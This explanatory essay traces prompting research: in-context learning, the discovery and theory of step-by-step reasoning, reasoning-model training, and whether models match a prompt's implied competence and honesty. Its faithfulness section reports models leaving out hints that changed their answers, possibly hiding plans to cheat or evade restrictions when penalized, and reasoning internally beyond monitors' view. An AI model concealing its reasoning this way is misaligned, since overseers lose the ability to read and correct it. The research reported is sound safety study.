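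Further training on instructions had a mixed effect. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with such training, followed reversed labels no better than chance, but it was better than plain PaLM at using meaningless labels, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. Post-training can apparently strengthen a model's reliance on the ordinary meaning of words while also improving its ability to learn arbitrary labels from examples.

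### Two abilities

Pan, Gao and colleagues tried to measure the two explanations separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023). They ran models from three families, including the original GPT-3, on 16 classification datasets with three kinds of prompt. The first had normal examples. The second had random labels, so a model could recognize the task but could not learn from how inputs and labels were paired. The third had no description of the task and used arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols as labels, so the model had to work out from the pairs what each label stood for.

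Performance with random labels hardly depended on model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points after eight examples. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly however many examples they got, but large ones improved steadily with more examples. At 16 examples, the full GPT-3 did as well with arbitrary labels as with normal ones.

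The model people argued about in 2020 could both learn a new task from examples and use them to identify a task it already knew. It could learn an arbitrary code from the prompt, but in the Google tests it did not follow one that contradicted the plain meaning of its labels. Reynolds and McDonell were right about translation, but their claim about examples in general was too broad.

How much the models learned is less clear, even with arbitrary labels. A model that learns that "0" marks bad reviews has learned a new name for a distinction it could already make. Pan and colleagues found that arbitrary labels worked less well on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the models seemed to rely more on natural wording and prior knowledge. They also acknowledge that their "task learning" may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the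 pattern in the prompt to something from training. Wei and colleagues offer a better candidate for real learning. The largest models they tested could classify points by a linear rule that only the examples revealed, and such a rule has no everyday meaning to recognize.

The Bayesian formula makes teaching a task even harder to distinguish from identifying it. If a model's concepts include one as general as "apply whatever rule fits these pairs", then identifying that concept and learning the rule are the same thing. The two explanations make different predictions only for a model with a fixed list of fairly specific tasks. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, still found it useful to separate recognizing a task from learning one. The two abilities competed during training, and models with stronger competition between them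 did worse with examples.

### Order and bias

Neither explanation, in its simple form, predicts that the order of the examples matters much. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four labeled movie reviews and asked it to judge others. Rearranging the same four reviews moved its accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

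They traced the instability to three biases:

- The model favored labels that were frequent in the prompt.
- It favored labels near the end. After three positive reviews and one negative, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- It favored words that were common in its training data. In sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", though both were equally common in the test.

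The first bias could also explain why one example can be worse than none. On the encyclopedia task, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no example to 25.9% with one, because the model kept repeating the example's label. Translation has no labels to repeat, so Curie can't have made exactly this error, but copying too much from a single example is a similar one.

Zhao and colleagues corrected for the biases by first testing the model on an input with no content. With one prompt, it rated the text "N/A" as 61.8% positive, when an unbiased model would give 50%. They then divided each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. If a real review scores 60% positive and 40% negative, dividing by 0.618 and 0.382 gives 0.97 and 1.05, so the corrected answer is negative. This calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points on some tasks, without any new examples. Much of what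 looked like inability was a bias toward certain answers, which the model could otherwise tell apart quite well.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Calibration raised the scores but left a large spread between orders. They looked for a rule for choosing an order and found none. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% on the next size down. Across the 24 orders, scores on the 2.7-billion- and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05. A user who had found a good order for one model therefore knew almost nothing about which order would work on the next, and any theory of why it worked was probably an explanation of a chance result.

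Bad orders usually made the model give one label far too often, so Lu and colleagues had the model write its own practice inputs and picked the orders that produced a balanced mix of labels on them. This gave an average relative improvement of 13% across eleven tasks. The method mattered less for the full-size GPT-3 on movie reviews, where its scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with 10.7 for the 2.7-billion-parameter version. But its standard deviation was still 7.3 points when it classified sentences as subjective or objective.

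Order sensitivity is a problem for the Bayesian account, since someone weighing independent clues should reach the same conclusion in any order. But it doesn't refute the version by Xie and colleagues, whose artificial networks also varied in accuracy by 10 to 40 points when the same examples were reordered, presumably because reordering changed the unnatural transitions between examples.

### Examples in newer models

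Order still matters in newer models, though usually less. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5 Nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They tried ten sets of examples, each in ten orders, on tasks ranging from sorting news stories to competition mathematics. Changing the order produced an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and changing the examples produced 2.3. GPT-5 Nano was slightly more sensitive to order than to the choice of examples. The most sensitive model, at 3.6 points, was a 1.5-billion-parameter one that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

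Li and colleagues could find a nearly optimal order of the examples by testing up to 128 orders on a few hundred practice questions. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set, so users still have no general rule to learn.

Their study included no prompts without examples, so it can't show whether reasoning models benefit from examples at all. DeepSeek wrote in its January 2025 report on R1 that few-shot prompts consistently made the model perform worse, and advised users to describe the problem and the desired format without examples. This is one developer's observation about one model, and the report gave no scores for the comparison, but it fits the idea of task location. A model trained to follow instructions and work through problems seldom needs examples to identify what the user wants, and a short solved example may lead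 it to use a worse method than it would have used otherwise.

Examples can still supply information that a model couldn't have got from training, such as how a particular company sorts its complaints. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, found that adding labeled examples similar to the text being classified raised one classification model's accuracy by 6 to 11 points and helped some others. Longer context windows also leave room for far more examples than GPT-3's did. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples at a time. When they reversed the sentiment labels, the model followed them poorly with only a few examples, but with enough examples it followed them almost as well as normal labels. Many examples can therefore teach a model to go against what it learned in training, even if a handful may do little more than identify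 a task.

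## How step-by-step prompting was found, explained and built into models

The solved examples in a GPT-3 prompt usually gave only questions and answers. In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon found that the model did better at arithmetic if a character in the story talked through the problem before answering. Google researchers published versions of the method in 2021 and 2022, and named it "chain of thought" in the second. Since 2024, AI companies have trained models to write out such steps without being told to.

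### The players and their transcripts

The earliest known examples of step-by-step prompting come from anonymous threads on 4chan's video game board, which Gwern lists in his *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*. GPT-3 failed at most multiplication when a prompt asked only for the answer, so players set up scenes in which a fictional character explained the calculation one step at a time. The character was Holo, a wolf goddess from the Japanese series *Spice and Wolf*, in one thread and Lilly, from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, in another. On July 17, 2020, a Twitter user known as KaryoKleptid posted two similar dialogues. Users also got GPT-3 to guess an answer and then check it.

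Reisner told this story in The Atlantic in April 2026. A summary of his article, Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, quotes one poster's theory that because the model came from human language, you had to "talk to it like a person to get a sensible answer". This theory might explain why a conversation worked better than a bare sum, but not why the steps mattered.

Later that summer, Zachary Robertson described a more deliberate version on LessWrong, in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*. To get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, he split the job between two sessions of the game. In one, GPT-3 took the first number off the list, and in the other it added that number to a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the total went correctly from 9 to 12, 16 and 21. It did worse with larger numbers. GPT-3 wrongly gave 483 as the sum of 455 and 38, and wrote that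 it had remembered to carry. After Robertson explained the mistake, it got two sums right and then gave 1,241 for 115 plus 23.

Robertson did much of the work himself. He steered GPT-3 toward a way of splitting the task, corrected its errors and carried results from one session to the other. One commenter warned that the most impressive demonstrations would be the ones where the human's contribution was hardest to see. Another pasted Robertson's opening question into the game and got nothing useful. A third recommended rerolling each answer until a good one came up and leaving it in the prompt, which works only for someone who can recognize a good answer. Other attempts failed. One player offered a character $1,000 to learn to balance parentheses, and GPT-3 tended to write that Bob had put the answer on the blackboard and that it was correct, without giving the answer.

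The game's maker, Latitude, also began using written steps. Its post *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (2021) describes bots that wrote a comment on a piece of text before giving it a score.

### Who deserves the credit

In 2017, before GPT-3, Wang Ling and colleagues trained a model to solve algebra problems using written explanations, and in 2021 OpenAI trained GPT-3 on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The players contributed a way to get the steps from a prompt, without training the model on worked solutions. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern says that nobody had predicted this and that academic groups have since "rediscovered" it several times under names such as "scratchpad". People make the same complaint about other prompting methods.

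Others doubt that the players influenced the researchers at all. They argue that writing out the steps is the obvious thing to try on a math problem, that people inside the labs had often discussed it, and that it caught on in 2022 because models had become large enough to benefit. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which named the method, credits Ling, OpenAI's worked solutions and earlier work at Google, and does not mention the players among its main influences.

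The published record does contain one connection. Reynolds and McDonell, who had followed the players' experiments, suggested in 2021 that a prompt could begin the answer with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) tested that sentence alongside the now famous "Let's think step by step". Wei and colleagues also cite Reynolds and McDonell, but on how much scores vary with the examples in a prompt. The players may therefore have had some influence on the instruction, but there is little evidence that they influenced the use of worked examples.

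### Text as working memory

Practitioners soon had a better explanation than the theory that prompting was like talking to a person. GPT-3 produces each token in a single pass through its 96 layers, called a forward pass, however hard the question is. Gwern argued on his *GPT-3* page that a problem may need too many consecutive operations to fit into one pass, even if the model can do each of them separately. But once the model has written "7 × 8 = 56", the 56 is part of the text, and the next pass can start from it.

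GPT-3 keeps some internal results, since it can reuse the numbers it computed for earlier tokens. But each layer can use only what lower layers have produced, so a result computed near the top can't go back to the lower layers for further processing unless the model writes it down as a token.

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, reached the same theory at Google and called the written steps a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, their model wrote that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, and finally 86. They expected the scratchpad to provide storage, let the model spend more passes on harder problems, and make small errors less likely to build up, since a written digit can't be partway between 6 and 7.

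*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) later supported part of the theory with a proof that a model of fixed depth can solve more problems if it writes intermediate tokens. For example, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no model of fixed depth can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps if it must answer immediately, but a model that writes down the positions after each swap can. The proof shows what such models could compute in principle, not that GPT-3 had learned to do it.

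Gwern speculates that GPT-3 needed a prompt to write out steps, even though they help so much, because people seldom show their work in ordinary text. A model that imitates such text goes straight to the answer and has to guess. This fits the view of a prompt as the start of a document, since a patient teacher's explanation contains steps and a list of sums and answers doesn't.

### A toy model of errors

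Gwern also gives a simple formula for the benefit. Suppose a problem takes n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any error spoils the answer. If the errors are independent, the probability of a correct answer is pⁿ. For five steps:

- at p = 0.9, the probability is 0.9⁵, or about 59%;
- at p = 0.99, it is 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

A modest improvement in each step therefore makes a large difference to the whole. Gwern guesses that without written steps, a model might have to be more than ten times larger to get the same gain. He also thinks small models gain little from writing out steps because they make too many errors at each one.

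The formula relies on the working-memory theory to explain why writing should raise p. It also assumes that somebody has already chosen the right steps. A model that misreads the question will fail however well it calculates. Splitting a problem doesn't always help, either. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time in one go gains nothing from splitting it into five steps that it gets right 90% of the time each.

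More importantly, the formula leaves out the model's corrections of its own mistakes. If a model catches and fixes half of them, 90% accuracy per step becomes 95%, and a five-step solution succeeds 77% of the time instead of 59%. Corrections matter more as solutions get longer. Without them, a thousand-step solution would need 99.93% accuracy at each step to succeed half the time.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a scratchpad of written steps preserves earlier results but doesn't check the move from one step to the next or keep alternatives. Researchers soon added external methods to address these gaps. One has the model write many solutions and takes the most common answer, while another explores a branching tree of partial solutions.

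### What the controlled tests found

Nye and colleagues first trained models of up to a billion parameters to add numbers of up to eight digits. With scratchpads, the larger models also solved some sums with nine or ten digits, while models trained without them failed completely on these longer sums. Scratchpads also helped a model with 137 billion parameters, which learned to use them from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 20.1% at evaluating polynomials and from 11% to 26.5% at predicting the output of short artificial Python programs.

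In the Python test, the model kept giving its final value the wrong variable name, and the researchers changed the scoring to accept this. Under the original rule, its score with the scratchpad was close to zero. In one test on programs written by people, the model scored 5% with scratchpads and 10% with direct answers when it had only a few hundred problems to train on. With more training data, scratchpads did better.

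Wei and colleagues wrote eight example problems with solutions worked out in ordinary language, rather than a fixed format, and put them in front of each new question. In their best-known illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, worked examples raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 18% to 57%, slightly above the previous record of 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 trained for the task.

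PaLM was a base model, so post-training can't explain this gain. But the method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical solutions and often scored lower than they did without writing out steps. Scores on problems that needed just one step rose very little or fell, as the working-memory theory predicts.

The researchers also tried three other prompts to find out why the steps helped:

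- The model wrote only an equation before its answer. This helped with problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is itself hard.
- The model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation. It scored about the same as with no steps, so extra passes alone were not enough.
- The model gave its answer first and the explanation afterward. This too made almost no difference, so the benefit didn't come just from reminding the model of relevant knowledge.

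These results favor the working-memory theory, since the model needed to write meaningful text before the answer. Wei and colleagues also concluded, much as Gwern had, that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

Kojima then removed the examples. He ended the prompt with "Let's think step by step", let the model write its solution, and used a second prompt to get the final answer. The table shows the results with text-davinci-002, the post-trained successor to GPT-3, next to the earlier ones.

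| Test | Model and prompt | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials (Nye and colleagues) | 137-billion-parameter model, four examples | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| GSM8K (Wei and colleagues) | PaLM, eight examples | 18% | 57% |
| GSM8K (Kojima) | text-davinci-002, no examples | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| MultiArith, easier word problems (Kojima) | text-davinci-002, no examples | 17.7% | 78.7% |

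The exact wording mattered less than the fame of "Let's think step by step" suggests. On MultiArith, the model scored 72.2% with the sentence from Reynolds and McDonell, not far below its score with the famous one. With "Don't think. Just feel." it scored 18.8%, about the same as with no instruction. A phrase seems to have worked if it got the model to write out a solution.

These tests were mostly arithmetic and puzzles. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024), Zayne Sprague and colleagues collected results from more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that written steps helped mostly where there was something to calculate and keep track of. In the published results, steps added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic, but only 0.7 on everything else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, up to 95% of the gain came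 from questions that contained an equals sign or led the model to write one in its response. Models did even better when they only set up the problem and ordinary software calculated the answer.

### From a prompt to a training method

A prompt can bring out only the kinds of solution that a model already tends to write. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues used training instead of prompting alone, in a method called STaR. They had a model write many solutions, kept those that reached the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behavior more likely, made this possible on a large scale. OpenAI released the first major reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but kept most of the details secret.

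DeepSeek published its method in January 2025. For an experimental model called R1-Zero, it started from a base model and used a prompt that told the model to reason first and answer afterward. The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. In the simplest case, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The training software then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

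A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the solution's reward and A is its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that solution. If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, without anyone marking the individual steps.

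R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The model also began to write much longer solutions, recheck its work and try other approaches. The pⁿ formula doesn't account for such corrections, which help explain how a model can write thousands of tokens without one error ruining the answer.

Whether this training creates new abilities or brings out existing ones is a later version of the 2020 argument about hidden abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models before and after such training up to several hundred attempts at each problem. The trained models won when each had one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved as many problems or more. Training had apparently made the models more reliable at finding solutions already within their reach. It isn't clear how far this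 applies to the most advanced models of 2026, which have had much more training. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

The old instruction to think step by step is mostly redundant for reasoning models, and OpenAI's guide tells users to leave it out. Lennart Meincke and colleagues (2025) tested it at the Wharton School on difficult science questions. It raised the scores of two small OpenAI reasoning models by about 3 points and lowered the score of one Google model by about the same amount, while answers took 20% to 80% longer. Ordinary chat models gained more on average, though a 2024 replication on several of them found no average gain. Many chat models now write out steps by default, so the instruction is often unnecessary.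 It still makes sense when an application would otherwise force a short answer to a problem that needs calculation.

Reasoning in steps can also make a model less accurate. Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024) chose tasks on which people do worse when they stop to think, such as judging by feel whether a string of letters follows a hidden grammar. On that task, an early version of o1 scored 36 percentage points lower than GPT-4o did when it answered without writing out steps.

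### Whether the steps show how the model got its answer

Written steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call the steps faithful if they accurately reflect the computation that produced the answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions that had reached the right answer and found only two with faulty reasoning. But a model can write sound steps without having used them to find the answer, and they left open whether the model was "reasoning" at all.

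Researchers at Anthropic tested this more directly in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written steps mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

Other experiments have tested whether the content of the steps matters. Quanta Magazine reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal task. In another study, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps from leading open reasoning models had "minimal causal impact" on answers to math questions. They could cut half the steps with little loss. Kambhampati suggests that the text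 works like mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they bring back something useful.

In a 2024 experiment at New York University, writing rows of dots helped small models solve artificial problems. Wei and colleagues had found no such benefit, but they only prompted their models to write dots, whereas the New York researchers trained theirs to use them, and found this hard to do. Dots give a model more room to compute in parallel, but since they are all alike, they can't record the result of one step for use in the next.

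The theory of working memory explains much of this evidence. A model that can answer in one pass doesn't need the steps, so they may be superfluous or a rationalization. If the problem is too long for one pass, some intermediate results have to appear in the text, though perhaps not in a form a person would recognize. Woodruff and colleagues, in a study listed in Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, estimated in 2026 that leading models solve three-minute problems about half the time without a chain of thought, which suggests where that limit lies. Longer problems probably depend on the written steps much more than multiple-choice questions with hints do.

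The critical findings also come mainly from smaller or open models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that earlier criticism by Apple researchers reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that OpenAI's newer models reason as a human would. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a rewritten summary instead.

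Safety teams read the steps anyway, because a model that plans to cheat on a test or get around a restriction will sometimes write down the plan before acting on it, even if the plan doesn't show in its final answer. But a chain of thought with no bad plans in it is weak evidence of good behavior, since a model may leave out what influenced it. Penalizing a model for writing down bad plans can make this worse, because it may learn to hide the plans and still carry them out. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models much reason to write faithful steps.

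Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth" to work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. In published versions of this technique, a model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. That would give the model some of the internal working memory that GPT-3 lacked, but safety teams would have less of its reasoning to read.

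## Whether models match the competence and honesty a prompt implies

Early GPT-3 users thought a prompt affected how good the answer would be, because a base model continues a text at the level of whoever seems to have written it. They warned each other to keep typos out of prompts, since text that seems to come from a foolish writer is most likely to continue foolishly. Sabeti's stories, with their "award winning" and "plz enjoy" openings, relied on the same idea. Users also applied it to honesty, expecting GPT-3 to invent an answer if the prompt already contained a few nonsense questions with serious answers.

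### Everyone who might have written the text

Reynolds and McDonell thought users should not picture GPT-3 as one person. Its probabilities cover all the ways that anyone might continue the prompt, including people the user never had in mind. For example, a user who asks for a thorough discussion partner that points out mistakes may get a comedy in which one character finds fault with everything. Reynolds and McDonell recommended writing the scene as a conversation between a teacher and a student, which implies the right behavior without listing it.

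On this view, a good prompt has to rule out the continuations the user doesn't want. In the translation test, the label "English:" left little room for anything except a translation. A line break or quotation marks around the French would only have made a second French sentence less likely.

The theory fits the Bayesian formula that Xie and colleagues used, with possible authors in place of concepts:

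p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | author, prompt) p(author | prompt)

The model's prediction is a sum over everyone who might have written the prompt, weighted by how likely each writer is. Suppose careful writers would answer a question correctly 95% of the time and careless ones 60%. If the model infers from a clean prompt that the writer is 80% likely to be careful, it will be right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 88% of the time. If typos lower that 80% to 30%, accuracy falls to 70.5%. Typos should not affect accuracy on questions that both kinds of writer get right. On other questions, they should reduce accuracy more in larger models, which are better at telling careful writers from careless ones.

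Users can easily misjudge what a phrase implies about its author. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) inserted 50 expressions of certainty, doubt or evidence into questions, such as "I'm sure it's" and "I think it's", and found that accuracy varied by more than 80%. Expressions of certainty gave lower accuracy than expressions of doubt, by 7% on average, even though a confident author might seem better informed. In a popular training dataset, they found that hesitant phrases often came from the answers on question-and-answer websites, while confident ones came more from the questions. The model may have been following where people use these phrases, which a prompt writer would not know.

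### Bugs in, bugs out

OpenAI tested the idea on code, where software can check quality by running the program. Codex was a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public Python code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 problems from their own benchmark. One function was supposed to list the planets between two others but returned nothing if the user named the outer planet first.

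Codex then attempted 158 problems, each preceded by three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or none. The examples never included the problem Codex had to solve, so it couldn't copy an answer or repeat a bug in the same function.

Codex wrote correct programs less often after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size, up to 12 billion parameters. (The Codex paper shows the pass rates only on a graph.) Telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so an ordinary prompt didn't get its best code either.

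*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. They improved even more after correct examples, so the gap between the two conditions grew.

Chen and colleagues called the result misalignment, as opposed to incompetence. By their definition, a model is misaligned if three things are true:

- it gives one output when the user would prefer another;
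- it is capable of giving the preferred output;
- it is capable of telling when the user wants which.

The first two are easy to show here, since users want working code and Codex wrote more of it after correct examples. For the third, the researchers assumed that a little extra training would teach Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code. They didn't test this, so it is the weakest part of the argument. They also doubted that language models have intentions in the usual sense, and wrote only that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as trying to help.

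The bugs did little damage, but the researchers worried about the trend. Companies could expect bigger models to fix incompetence, but this problem seemed likely to get worse with size. The researchers proposed labeling training code by quality and then putting the "high quality" label in every prompt, a systematic version of Sabeti's "award winning". They also suggested training on human feedback.

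An alternative explanation is that strange input confused Codex. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely, because they had chosen bugs that are common on GitHub, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos. But bugs can also make a model less accurate without the model imitating them. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the bug inside the function that the model had to finish. Models that solved 41% to 55% of the problems when given a clean beginning solved only 0.5% to 3% when given a buggy one, which was worse than the 4% to 9% they solved with no beginning.

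In 90% of cases, the models' usual completions were the same with the bug as without it. A model that imitates a careless programmer has to respond to signs of carelessness, so this much larger drop is not evidence for the implied-author theory. The Codex result is better evidence, because its bugs were in separate, finished functions and could affect the new code only by changing how the model wrote it. But Codex may have been continuing a pattern of faulty solutions without representing any author, and the experiment can't distinguish that from imitating a careless programmer.

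### "Yo be real"

The best-known test of GPT-3's honesty in 2020 was programmer Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He used OpenAI's suggested prompt for questions and answers, which began with five sensible questions and correct answers. GPT-3 then answered correctly that a giraffe has two eyes, but it also said that a foot has two, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. Lacker thought GPT-3 wasn't quite able to call a question nonsense or say "I don't know", but he noted that his prompt had no examples of nonsense questions.

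Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied on Twitter that a prompt needs to establish what the AI in the conversation can and can't do. He wrote that GPT-3 wasn't trying to be right but "trying to complete what it thinks the AI would do". In his prompt, he described the AI as brilliant, told it to answer "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two examples. GPT-3 then flagged nonsense questions. Gwern called such instructions "uncertainty prompts".

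Cammarata told Sabeti that he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Sabeti ran a larger test. He set the temperature to 0 and recorded the probabilities for the first word of each answer. With Cammarata's prompt, the answer to the question about bonks had a 36% probability of starting with "yo", which began an objection, and a 17.5% probability of starting with "A". When Sabeti typed the "A" himself, GPT-3 completed the false answer that a quoit has two bonks. The new prompt had made this answer less likely than an objection but had not ruled it out.

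With a longer prompt, GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of its seven false alarms were questions that nobody could answer from public knowledge, such as what Larry Page's Gmail password was. However, GPT-3 predicted without objection that the Yankees would win the World Series in 2055. It also said that a person could ride a mouse and walk to Mars.

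GPT-3 relied at least partly on surface resemblance when it judged whether Sabeti's questions were nonsense. It first called "How does a computer hard drive work?" nonsense. Sabeti noticed that both questions in his prompt that began with "How" were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones, and GPT-3 then answered correctly. His totals count this question as a success. Because the prompt also contained "Where do rocks learn to play piano?", GPT-3 flagged "Where do people learn to play piano?" as nonsense too.

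The dispute resumed in 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in The Economist that GPT-3's answers to absurd questions showed it understood nothing. *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense*, a post on LessWrong, replied with a version of Cammarata's prompt. One commenter objected that telling a model some questions are nonsense makes them much easier to spot. He guessed that a model might normally assign a 1 in 10,000 probability to a question being nonsense, but 1 in 3 once told.

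By Bayes' rule, a model that expects one question in three to be nonsense needs evidence eight times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one before it can be 80% sure that a question is nonsense. If it expects one in 10,000, it needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely. Weak clues, such as two words that seldom appear together, might be enough in the first case but not in the second. Results from an uncertainty prompt therefore show that GPT-3 had some information about which questions made sense, but not that it understood the questions well.

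Davis, the critic who had worked with Marcus, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) added a third option, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that the model couldn't answer. GPT-3 responded "yo be real" when he asked whether any Dutch landscape paintings were within a mile of a hot dog stand, an odd but meaningful question. It responded "I don't know" when he asked whether Charlemagne smoked tobacco and whether a tomato could sit on a driver's license. Of the seven questions it did answer, it got five right. From a very small sample, Davis judged that GPT-3 sorted the questions better than chance but not reliably.

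### Common misconceptions and guessing

People write down many false beliefs, so a model that predicts their writing well should reproduce them. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested this in *TruthfulQA* (2021) with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as one about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. Their standard prompt reused some of Lacker's opening questions and added one about the square root of banana, with the answer "I have no comment".

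The most truthful model was GPT-3 with a prompt that warned it about myths and told it to decline unless it was certain. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, although they did better on ordinary trivia in the same format. This fits the theory, since a better imitator also learns people's mistakes better. But the researchers had dropped many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, so its score understates how truthful it would be on typical questions.

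A model needs some information about what it knows in order to decline at the right moments. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models of up to 52 billion parameters propose answers and then estimate the probability that each was true. In a suitable format, the large models were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers they rated 70% likely were correct. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. The predictions worked fairly well on familiar kinds of question but were poorly calibrated on new kinds. Cammarata's prompt probably worked because it gave GPT-3 a way to express this kind of information.

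Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues explained in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) why models so often guess anyway. A base model is bound to make some mistakes about arbitrary facts, such as a birthday that appeared only once in its training text. Post-training could teach it to decline, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns none, so companies that train models to do well on these benchmarks are training them to guess.

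Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is three points, so a guess that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average, and the model scores better by declining.

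They also showed that permission to decline doesn't always stop a model from guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three tries.

Models from different companies now differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining on its AA-Omniscience test, counting only the questions the model fails to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate doesn't mean a model knows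 more, since one that declined every question would score 0%. But the differences are so large that a company's choices in training probably matter more than the wording of a prompt.

### Who is asking

When a base model continues a prompt, the question and the answer may well come from the same hand, so a sloppy question suggests a sloppy answer. Post-training separates the two. The user writes one part of the text and a trained assistant writes the other, so a user's typos no longer imply anything about the assistant's competence. The assistant may still treat people differently according to who they seem to be. (Telling the assistant that it is an expert is a different technique, with its own evidence.)

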